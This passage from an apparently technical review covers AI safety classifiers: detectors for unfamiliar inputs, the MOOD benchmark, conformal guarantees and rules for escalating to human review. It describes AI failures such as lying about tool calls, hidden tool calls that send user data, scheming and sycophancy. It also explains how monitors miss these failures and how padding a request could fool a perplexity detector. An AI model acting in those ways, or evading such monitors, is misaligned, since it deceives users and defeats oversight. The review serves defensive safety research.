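| Mahalanobis distance | $\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$ | Hidden states, with their mean and covariance over training texts |
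| Nearest neighbors | $\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$ | Hidden states, with one stored vector per training text |
| Perplexity | $\exp\bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$ | A language model trained on familiar text |

Here $p_c$ and $z_c$ are the probability and logit for class $c$, and $h$ is the model's internal vector for the input. The training texts' vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest to $h$. The language model assigns each of the input's $T$ tokens $x_t$ a probability $q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ based on the tokens before it.

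*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the maximum softmax probability as the field's standard baseline. For a guard with two labels, it equals $\sigma$ of the absolute logit gap, so it adds no information beyond the guard's confidence. If the guard gives the forged polling notice a 0.993 probability of being safe, this detector classifies the notice as familiar.

The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. A guard gives the same probabilities for logits of 12 and 10 as for logits of −7 and −9, but the energies are −12.1 and 6.9. Vaze and colleagues prefer the highest logit to the highest probability for similar reasons. However, the training loss doesn't fix the level of the logits, which is a weakness of both scores on a guard and is also why the energy score works poorly on rewards.

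The other three detectors compare the input with training data. They also work for reward models, which have no class probabilities.

Mahalanobis distance takes account of which features normally occur together. Suppose $h$ has two entries, one for how official a message sounds and one for how many dates and addresses it contains. Over the safe training messages, each entry has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The squared distance is then

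$$D^2 = \frac{h_1^2 - 1.6\,h_1h_2 + h_2^2}{0.36}.$$

An official message full of dates, at (2, 2), has a distance of 2.1. An equally official message with hardly any dates, at (2, −2), has a distance of 6.3, although both points are 2.8 from the mean in a straight line. If the training messages follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.0 flags 1% of them. That threshold flags the second message but not the first. The forged polling notice would probably lie near the first message, so this detector would miss it too.

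### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) tests whether detectors help guards catch new kinds of failure. Existing guards have trained on so much safety data that finding a failure they haven't seen would take a research project of its own, and developers would soon add that failure to the next guards' training data. The researchers therefore trained their own guards on a narrow set of 85,164 labeled conversations and tested them on failures they had left out. They call this benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

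Four of its seven test sets have unfamiliar prompts:

- **Jailbreaks**, such as a request to sabotage an aircraft written in a simple cipher.
- **Lies about tool calls.** In one example, a call to create a playlist returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- **Hidden tool calls.** In one, the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone else without saying so.
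- **Insecure code**, which the assistant hands over without a warning.

The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses:

- **Scheming**, in which the assistant's written reasoning plans to harm the user without being detected.
- **Extreme sycophancy**, or flattery at the expense of the truth.
- **Controlling**, in which the assistant subtly steers users into harmful behavior.

A language model checked samples of the training data for each failure's defining property. It flagged few examples, most of them by mistake. Even so, the failures are not new to the underlying language models, whose pretraining text surely includes insecure code and flattery.

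The researchers added the detector's score, weighted by $\lambda$, to the guard's score, $S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda S_{\text{detector}}$. Without using any unfamiliar data, they chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by a guard built on the nine-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2.

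| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
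| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report an average rise in recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard already caught. On the seven held-out failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%, and jailbreaks account for over 40% of the gain.

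None of the four monitors in the table caught a tenth of the insecure code or of either kind of tool-call failure, and no other method the researchers tried caught a fifth. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and a lie about a tool call may contain only a few unusual ones. If 190 tokens have a surprisal of 2 and ten have 8, the average is 2.3, hardly more than in an ordinary conversation. Flattery uses unusual words throughout the response, so its average is higher.

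The Mahalanobis detector has a different problem because it measures distance in the guard's own hidden states, and training a guard can erase distinctions that don't help separate safe from unsafe conversations. In a larger guard, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. The detector gave the largest relative improvements on failures far from this line, such as insecure code, but recall on those failures had started near zero. It helped less with sycophancy and controlling behavior, which lay close to the line.

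Two other ways of measuring uncertainty gave weaker results. Taking the highest score from five separately trained guards did slightly worse than using one guard, because their outputs were almost the same. Asking an instruction-tuned model how certain it was and adding its answer to the guard's score raised average recall to 41.2%.

Feng and colleagues also report that detectors helped more than using a guard with 20 times as many parameters. This holds narrowly for guards built on Qwen2.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone, but the smaller guard caught fewer familiar unsafe conversations. The claim doesn't hold for Gemma 2, where the two-billion-parameter guard with both detectors reached 34.8% and the 27-billion-parameter guard alone reached 40.4%.

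### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The benchmark includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text. The Gemma guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to familiar conversations. Perplexity looks like the better choice here, because it provided more than half of the gain in recall with about a ninth of the Swahili false alarms.

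The guard's perfect score on Swahili doesn't show that it can detect harmful Swahili conversations, because the benchmark has none. A guard that labeled every Swahili conversation safe would get the same score.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector cut its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because the detector measures distance from the mean in standard deviations, and a few extreme values can greatly increase the standard deviation. Suppose 1,000 safe messages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili messages lie at 30. Adding 20 of them raises the standard deviation to 4.3 and moves the mean to 0.6, so the distance of a Swahili message falls from 30 to 6.9.

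The correction also makes everything else in that direction look more familiar. A harmful message at 15 would now have a distance of only 3.4. The unchanged recall suggests that this had little effect in MOOD, whose harmful test sets are not in Swahili. Someone must also notice the false alarms and confirm that the messages are harmless, and each new language or format may need its own examples.

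### Modeling only safe text

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) model about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly from public collections of instructions for chatbots, and treat anything atypical as a threat. They use no harmful examples. They report state-of-the-art results across 18 benchmarks, with up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialized safety models.

Three language models turn each message into vectors. For each vector, the method computes four features from distances to its neighbors. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the safe reference messages, and let $B_k(x_i)$ be the ball around $x_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest safe message. For a test message $y$, let $B_k(y)$ be the ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest *test* message. Two of the features are

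$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}[y \in B_k(x_i)], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}[x_i \in B_k(y)].$$

This "recall" is a feature of one message, not the share of harmful messages caught. The other two are yes-or-no versions, which record whether $y$ lies in any safe message's ball and whether any safe message lies in the ball around $y$. A final model, fitted to the features of safe messages, flags unusual combinations of these features.

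The researchers measured the share of safe prompts each method flags when it catches 95% of harmful text. The table compares the better of their method's two variants with the best competing guard or commercial service on some of the benchmarks.

| Harmful text | Trust The Typical | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson, hateful and offensive tweets | 3.5% | 10.7% |
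| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench, harmful requests | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails, harmful prompts | 78.5% | 72.7% |

The largest reductions come from comparisons with DuoGuard, a small guard that flagged 75.2% of the safe prompts in the OffensEval test. Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, flagged 51.7%, so the reduction relative to it is about 26-fold. On the Davidson tweets the reduction is threefold, and a competitor did better on three of the seven benchmarks in the table.

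### Harm or style

These results still look much better than MOOD's, probably mainly because of the test data. In most of these tests, the safe text is instructions to a chatbot, while the harmful text comes from other sources, including Twitter and comment sections. A detector could do very well just by distinguishing tweets from instructions, the same kind of shortcut as a guard learning to recognize its datasets. A set of harmless tweets would be a good control, because a detector that flags them as often as offensive ones has learned the style of the source.

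The results are worse when safe and harmful text come from the same source. Ganguly and colleagues trained and tested with OR-Bench's own safe prompts, which are designed to look harmful. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for a Llama Guard model with one billion parameters. On Anthropic's preference data, with chosen responses treated as safe and rejected ones as harmful, every method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. This test is harder than it needs to be, because a rejected response is often just the less helpful of two harmless ones.

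The WildGuardMix test has a more specific flaw. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled harmful or written in an adversarial style. Flagging a harmless prompt written like a jailbreak therefore counted as correct, although a guard should let it through. The safe half of the test came from the usual instruction collections.

In the multilingual tests, the AUROC on one benchmark was about 0.98 in all 14 languages, including English, so the method wasn't only detecting foreign languages. But the tests don't include harmless prompts in the same style and languages as the harmful ones. Such prompts matter because MOOD's Mahalanobis detector, for example, would have looked excellent on harmful Swahili if it hadn't also been tested on harmless Swahili.

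The "recall" feature also makes the test differ from real use, because it compares test messages with each other. If a test contains thousands of offensive tweets, each tweet's nearest neighbors are other tweets, so the ball around it is small and contains almost no safe messages. A single offensive tweet among 10,000 ordinary prompts would have ordinary prompts as its nearest neighbors, and its ball would contain about as many safe messages as the ball around any other message. Without the two features that depend on other test messages, the false-alarm rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. An operator who screens messages one at a time should expect a rate closer to the higher figures, even if the style of the source still helps.

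Image benchmarks have a similar weakness. In one, researchers train a network on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, then test whether it flags bees and babies as unfamiliar. Vaze and colleagues point out that the network may be responding to low-level differences between the pictures. They built harder tests from closely related classes, such as species of birds. The best method's AUROC was 79.3% when the new species resembled the known ones and 88.3% when they differed more.

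An auditor can test a safety classifier's detector for unfamiliar inputs with four groups of messages from one source: familiar and safe, familiar and harmful, unfamiliar and safe, and unfamiliar and harmful. The detector adds useful evidence of harm only if it flags unfamiliar harmful messages clearly more often than unfamiliar safe ones.

### Whether a better guard would do as well

Ordinary improvements to the classifier may provide some of the benefit of a detector. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between an image classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting new ones. They improved a plain classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and other standard techniques. On the hardest of the usual benchmarks, its AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7% with the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. Using the highest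 logit as the score instead gave 83.0%. A specialized open-set method with similar training improvements reached 82.5%. Averaged over six benchmarks, that method and the highest logit differed by 0.03 points.

MOOD partly supports this view for guards. Going from two billion to nine billion parameters raised the Gemma guard's average recall from 29.5% to 38.8%, while adding both detectors to the smaller guard raised it only to 34.8%. Detectors still helped the larger guards in most cases. They added about 7 points at each of the three Qwen sizes. On the largest Gemma guard, the two together added only 0.4 points, although Mahalanobis distance alone added 2.6. Feng and colleagues suspect that this guard needed different training settings.

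Training on more kinds of failure helped more than the detectors did. Feng and colleagues trained the nine-billion-parameter guard on the original data plus six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each failure. Average recall was 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard and 39% with both detectors. Part of this gain comes from similarity between the test sets, since two of the seven involve tool calls.

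To separate the effect of similarity from that of variety, the researchers also trained six guards, each on one extra failure. They counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The six guards caught an average of 47%, so most of the gain didn't require one guard to learn from all six failures. The comparison somewhat understates the value of variety, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%. Variety clearly helped with scheming, where recall rose from 58% for the six guards to 82% for the single guard trained on all six failures, and with hidden tool calls, where it rose from 24% to 41%. For insecure code, that single guard caught only 2%.

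A developer with time for only one improvement should probably add more varied training examples. A detector is worth adding afterward, because it takes little effort and the next failure may not resemble any of the examples.

### When detection is impossible

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 paper, analyzes when an algorithm that sees only familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. To count as learning, the algorithm's error must approach the lowest possible value as the training set grows, whatever the unfamiliar data are. Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this in general if familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap.

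Suppose a tenth of familiar messages are official notices, and half of all traffic is unfamiliar. If nine tenths of the unfamiliar messages are also notices, the detector should flag every notice, because it would then misclassify notices making up 5% of traffic instead of 45%. If none of the unfamiliar messages are notices, it should pass every notice. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

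Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and even under a weaker definition of learning that lets the number of examples needed depend on the data. Detection becomes possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. The nearest-neighbor detector with $k = 1$ can then accept an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. Assumptions about how smoothly the data are distributed can also make detection possible.

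The distance assumption will often fail for guards. Nothing in the text of the forged polling notice shows that its address is wrong, so no measure of distance between texts can detect the forgery. Detecting it requires outside information, such as the official list of polling places.

Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. Detectors may still be useful in particular settings, and the paper's theory supports detection when the unfamiliar data clearly differ from the familiar data in both content and style. But many harmful messages don't clearly differ in either. When Ganguly and colleagues applied plain Mahalanobis distance to AdvBench, the AUROC was 0.27, so a random harmful request usually looked *more* typical than a random safe prompt.

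Attackers can also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes attacks that slightly alter an unfamiliar image until a detector accepts it. Its defense scores many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and uses the median score and how much the scores vary. The experiments cover only images. For text, an attacker might lower the average perplexity of a harmful request by surrounding it with ordinary conversation.

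### Six more catches among 10,000 false flags

Harmful conversations are rare in most traffic, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than catches. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful in the same mix as MOOD's average, and the monitor flags 1% of the safe ones. Using the average recall of the Gemma guard at three false-alarm rates gives:

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Caught by the guard alone | Caught with both detectors |
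|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 5,000 | 34 | 36 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 39 | 45 |
| 2% | About 20,000 | 44 | 50 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard with the detector catches six more harmful conversations than the guard alone. Both produce about 10,000 false flags, so only about one flag in 220 is correct with the detector, compared with about one in 260 without it. If an operator instead runs the detector as a separate alarm with its own 1% false-alarm rate, there could be nearly twice as many false flags.

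If the guard's threshold is loosened so that it flags 2% of safe conversations, the guard alone catches 44 harmful ones, almost as many as the guard and detectors together catch at 1%. Adding the detectors therefore avoids about 10,000 false flags while catching roughly the same number of harmful conversations. At 0.5%, the detectors catch only two more harmful conversations, so an operator who can review few flags gains little from them.

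All of these figures assume that safe traffic resembles the training data. If 2% of the conversations were harmless but in a language new to the detector, and it flagged them at the same rate as Swahili, they would add about 19,600 false flags. A chatbot with a narrow purpose has less of this problem. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the familiar text and subjects such as philosophy and cooking as the unfamiliar text, nearly every detector they tried separated the two almost perfectly. A homework helper that only does mathematics could reject other subjects without checking whether the request is harmful.

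## Deciding when to abstain and what happens next

A general-purpose chatbot can't reject every unusual message, and its operator can't have people read them all. So the operator needs a rule that uses the guard's score, and any unfamiliarity score, to choose one of three actions: allow the message, block it, or abstain and send it for review.

Coverage is the share of messages that the system decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. If $a_i$ is 1 when the system decides message $i$ and 0 when it abstains, and $e_i$ is 1 when its verdict is wrong, then

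$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i a_i e_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

A guard that decides 9,000 of 10,000 messages and gets 180 of those wrong has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 2%. Hu's error rates on the most confident half of each model's predictions were selective risks at 50% coverage.

A useless guard can have a low selective risk. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a guard that allows every message has a selective risk of 0.5% at full coverage, so an auditor should also report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on the messages decided automatically.

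### The cheapest action at each score

Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 5 and a review costs 1, and reviewers are always right. For a message that is harmful with probability $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{allow: } 100p, \qquad \text{block: } 5(1-p), \qquad \text{review: } 1.$$

Review has a lower expected cost than allowing a message when $p$ is above 0.01, and a lower expected cost than blocking it when $p$ is below 0.8. The operator should therefore allow messages with $p$ below 0.01, block those with $p$ above 0.8 and review the rest. For other costs, the lower threshold is $c_{\text{review}}/c_{\text{miss}}$ and the upper threshold is $1 - c_{\text{review}}/c_{\text{false alarm}}$. This policy is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. In the rule's basic form, a classifier abstains when its highest class probability is below a fixed threshold.

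Reviews are most valuable at a score of about 0.048 (5/105), where an operator without reviewers would switch from allowing to blocking. A review there reduces the expected loss by 3.8, compared with 1.5 at a score of 0.5, where blocking already keeps the loss fairly low.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss 5% of harmful messages and wrongly block 5% of benign ones, a review costs $1 + 5p + 0.25(1-p)$, and the review range shrinks to between 0.013 and 0.38. The upper limit falls so far because blocking avoids the high cost of a reviewer missing a harmful message.

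The rule works only if $p$ is close to the true probability. Suppose a guard gives a new version of the forged polling notice a score of 0.003. The expected loss from allowing it appears to be 0.3, so the rule allows it, but the actual loss is 100. The operator could lower the review limit to 0.002, but would also have to review every benign message above that limit. If 60,000 of the day's messages score higher than the forgery, any threshold on this score that catches it will also send those 60,000 to review. The ranking is wrong, and correcting it requires information that the score doesn't contain.

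### Combining confidence with unfamiliarity

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat ambiguity and unfamiliarity as two parts of one problem. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ that of unfamiliar ones. The system minimizes

$$(1-c)\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong and not abstaining}) + c\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{not abstaining}),$$

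while abstaining on no more than a set share of all inputs. The weight $c$ expresses how bad it is to decide an unfamiliar input automatically. Any such decision counts as an error, even if the label happens to be right.

The limit on abstentions can be replaced by a cost $c_{\text{in}}$ for abstaining on a familiar input and a cost $c_{\text{out}}$ for deciding an unfamiliar one. At a particular input $x$, deciding then costs

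$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(x)\,\bigl(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(x),$$

and abstaining costs $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the optimal rule, which is to abstain when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\bigl(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

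With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.1$, the system abstains when the left side is above 0.2.

| Message | Highest class probability | $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$ | Left side | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0.997 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Decide |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.35 | Abstain |
| Unfamiliar, with a confident verdict | 0.997 | 5 | 0.50 | Abstain |

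Setting $c_{\text{out}}$ to zero gives Chow's rule, under which the system would decide the last message automatically. If the two costs add up to 1, the decision depends only on the density ratio, and the system would decide the ambiguous message.

Nobody knows the true density ratio, so Narasimhan and colleagues substitute the score of an existing detector. They tested the rule on image classifiers, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and $c = 0.75$. The table shows their combined error (lower is better), averaged over all abstention rates, for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One detector measures how much of the network's internal vector lies outside the directions common in training, and the other uses the vector's size.

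| Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | Combined, direction detector | Combined, size detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

With the direction detector, the combined rule beat every alternative on five of eight test sets but did worse than confidence alone on the other three. With the size detector, it did worse than confidence alone on all eight. The quality of the detector therefore matters more than the form of the rule, and a poor detector can make abstention worse.

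Unlabeled traffic can improve the estimate. For a smaller image classifier, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a version of the rule on a mixture of images, 10% of them unfamiliar. When the test used the same source of unfamiliar images, the error on pictures of places fell from 0.318 to 0.199. When the sources differed, the versions trained only on familiar images often did better. Training on last month's traffic will therefore probably help more with harms already present in it than with new ones.

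The objective treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which rarely suits a guard. An operator can instead adjust the probability in the cost rule. Let $u$ be the estimated chance that a message is unfamiliar, and $h$ the share of unfamiliar messages that past reviews found harmful. If the guard's score carries no information about unfamiliar messages, the adjusted probability is

$$p' = (1-u)\,p + u\,h.$$

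For the forgery, with $p = 0.003$, $u = 0.9$ and $h = 0.02$, this gives 0.018, so the operator should review it. With $h = 0.005$, it gives 0.005, so the operator should allow it. The lower value of $h$ may be more realistic. In the earlier example based on MOOD's recall figures, only about one flag in 220 was correct, so reviewing every flag would be worthwhile only if one miss were worse than about 220 reviews. The calculation also assumes that the detector flags the forgery as unfamiliar, and it may not.

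### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. The standard version, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* applies it to guards, works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ labeled messages that the guard did not train on.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the guard gave to the correct label.
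3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take number $\lceil(1-\epsilon)(n+1)\rceil$ as the cutoff $q$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error rate.
4. For a new message, put a label in the set if 1 minus its probability is at most $q$.
5. Decide automatically if the set contains exactly one label, and abstain otherwise.

With $n = 999$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 900th number. If the cutoff is 0.6, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.4. A message with a 0.45 probability of harm gets both labels, so it goes to review.

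The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration messages and the new message is equally likely. The new message's number is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the 900th. This holds however inaccurate the guard is, although a bad guard will produce many sets with both labels. In conformal papers, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right label. This report uses "hit rate" for that share, because "coverage" already means the share decided automatically.

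A new kind of harm breaks exchangeability. If the calibration data contained no forged notices, a forgery's possible ranks are not all equally likely. A forgery scored 0.003 has the number 0.997, far above the cutoff, so its set contains only "safe" and the system allows it without abstaining.

The hit rate is also only an average. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the standard method doesn't guarantee a hit rate for each subgroup, and cites a proof that no method can do so exactly without further assumptions. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a guard can reach a 90% hit rate overall with 91% on benign messages and zero on harmful ones. Computing a separate cutoff from harmful examples fixes this for known harms, provided future harmful messages resemble those examples.

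*Online Shift Detection* measured hit rates for four guards, with a target of 90%. The rates were between 88% and 91.5% on benign messages like the calibration data. On paraphrased harmful prompts, they fell to 39.5% for a DeBERTa classifier, 17.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 19% for ShieldGemma. Unfamiliar wording can't fully explain these drops, because every calibration message was benign and every later message was labeled harmful. Some of the paraphrases were also refusals by the model asked to write them. The results are best read as showing how badly the average hit rate can miss its target when the mix of labels changes.

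One proposed fix is to give more weight to calibration messages that resemble the new traffic. For three of the four guards, the model estimating the weights separated calibration messages from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration message the same minimum weight. Reducing the guards' internal vectors to 32 dimensions helped on a set of real jailbreaks, where Llama Guard's hit rate rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But reweighting can only use examples that someone has already collected and labeled.

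Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, avoid assuming exchangeability by continually sending randomly chosen messages to a labeler. Their system uses the answers to adjust how many labels it includes in each prediction set. They tested it on a 14-way classifier of safety risks, whose accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on adversarial rewrites. Labeling about 5% of traffic was enough to keep the hit rate above the guaranteed minimum.

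That minimum can be low. With $M$ possible thresholds, $T$ messages and a parameter $\beta$ that the operator chooses, the expected hit rate is at least

$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln M}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

This guarantees only about 50% for the 6,404 rewritten prompts, with $M = 32$ and $\beta = 0.75$. For a million messages, it guarantees about 70% while labeling 1% of them. The guarantee holds for any sequence of messages fixed in advance, including one with new harms. But it is an average, so the system could miss every example of a rare harm and still meet it.

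### Guarantees for judges and for generated text

A developer may care more about selective risk than about sets of labels. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) control this risk for language models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. The judge abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, which the researchers choose using a few hundred human-labeled pairs. They start with a very strict threshold and gradually lower it. At each step, they compute a 90% confidence upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, and they stop before this limit exceeds the target.

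Suppose the target is at most 15% disagreement and 300 calibration pairs are above the threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 30 of them, the upper limit is about 13% and the threshold passes. With 40 disagreements, the observed rate of 13% is within the target, but the threshold fails because the upper limit is about 16%.

Jung and colleagues used three judges and passed a pair of responses to a stronger judge only when the weaker one lacked confidence. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses.

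| Method, with a target of 85% agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its stated confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold chosen without a safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, threshold chosen with the upper limit | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The full method met its target slightly more often than the promised 90% of the time. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value almost never met the target, and ignoring sampling error met it about half the time.

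The guarantee assumes that calibration pairs and later pairs come from the same distribution. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, the guarantee still held more than 90% of the time. This was a mild change, because the prompts and voters came from the same website. The judges abstained mainly on ambiguous pairs. People agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on the pairs the judges skipped and 90.2% on those they decided. The experiment doesn't test whether the judges would abstain on an unfamiliar kind of response.

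A guarantee also depends on how error is defined. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) describe a system that checks a chatbot's text claim by claim and rewrites claims that a guard flags as risky. They certify settings that keep the risk below 0.10, and every certified setting stayed below that limit on two benchmarks of harmful requests, even with attack strings added. However, they define the risk of a response as 1 minus the guard's probability that it is safe. A hundred forged polling notices that the guard scores at 0.003 would therefore have a measured risk of 0.003, even though all of them are harmful. The certificate covers only the harm that the guard can detect. Certifying a limit on actual harm would require labels from people or another source outside the guard.

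### Learning when to escalate

A developer can train a second model to predict when the guard is wrong, rather than using the guard's confidence directly. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Performance Predictors* for language models that moderate online content. Their second model is linear, and its inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderator model's stated confidence, and two extra answers the moderator model can give, "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". Reviewers could look for missing context when the evidence is inconclusive, while an inconclusive definition means the operator needs to work on the policy.

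GPT-4o mini made about 900 text decisions, of which 150 were wrong. The best simple confidence rule sent 331 of the decisions to review, while the learned rule sent 148. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell by 71%, from $132 to $38.

Their formula overstates the saving. It adds the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error caught, so each catch counts twice. Reviewing nothing cost $127, or about $0.85 per error, and a review cost about 64% as much as an error, so the 148 reviews cost about $80. The reported total implies that reviewers caught about 100 errors, and the other 50 cost about $42. The learned rule's full cost was therefore roughly $120, only slightly less than reviewing nothing. By the same calculation, the simple rule cost about $220. The learned rule is clearly better, but when a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing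 saves money only if the model is more likely than not to be wrong.

Results were mixed on a harder set of 1,500 videos in 12 languages. The learned rule reduced the reported cost for GPT-4o mini from $37 to $22, but for two Qwen models and a Llama model it did no better than the best simple rules. Bachar and colleagues trained and tested each rule on the same dataset, so they didn't measure how the rules handle new kinds of content.

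Review can also mean passing an input from the first classifier to a stronger model, which helps only if the stronger model would do better. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) define the value of calling the stronger model as the probability it gives to the correct label minus the probability the first classifier gives to that label, and they train a small model to predict this value. In one example, a user asks how to damage someone's car. The first classifier was confidently wrong, and the message ranked only 100th of 128 by uncertainty, so sending the most uncertain 20% to the stronger model would have missed it. Its predicted value was high enough for it to be sent.

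With 35% of messages going to the stronger model, this method was 2.8 points more accurate than choosing messages by uncertainty. It can therefore catch some confident errors that Chow's rule misses. But Pona and colleagues trained the predictor on labeled examples from the same four datasets they tested it on, and its limit on the number of calls holds only if traffic stays the same. The predictor probably can't predict when a call would help with a harm unlike any in those examples.

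### When the review queue fills up

A review causes more delay when more messages are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best rule is to send an answer to an expert when the expected cost of accepting it exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra delay the review causes. As the queue grows, the system should accept answers it would otherwise have sent for review.

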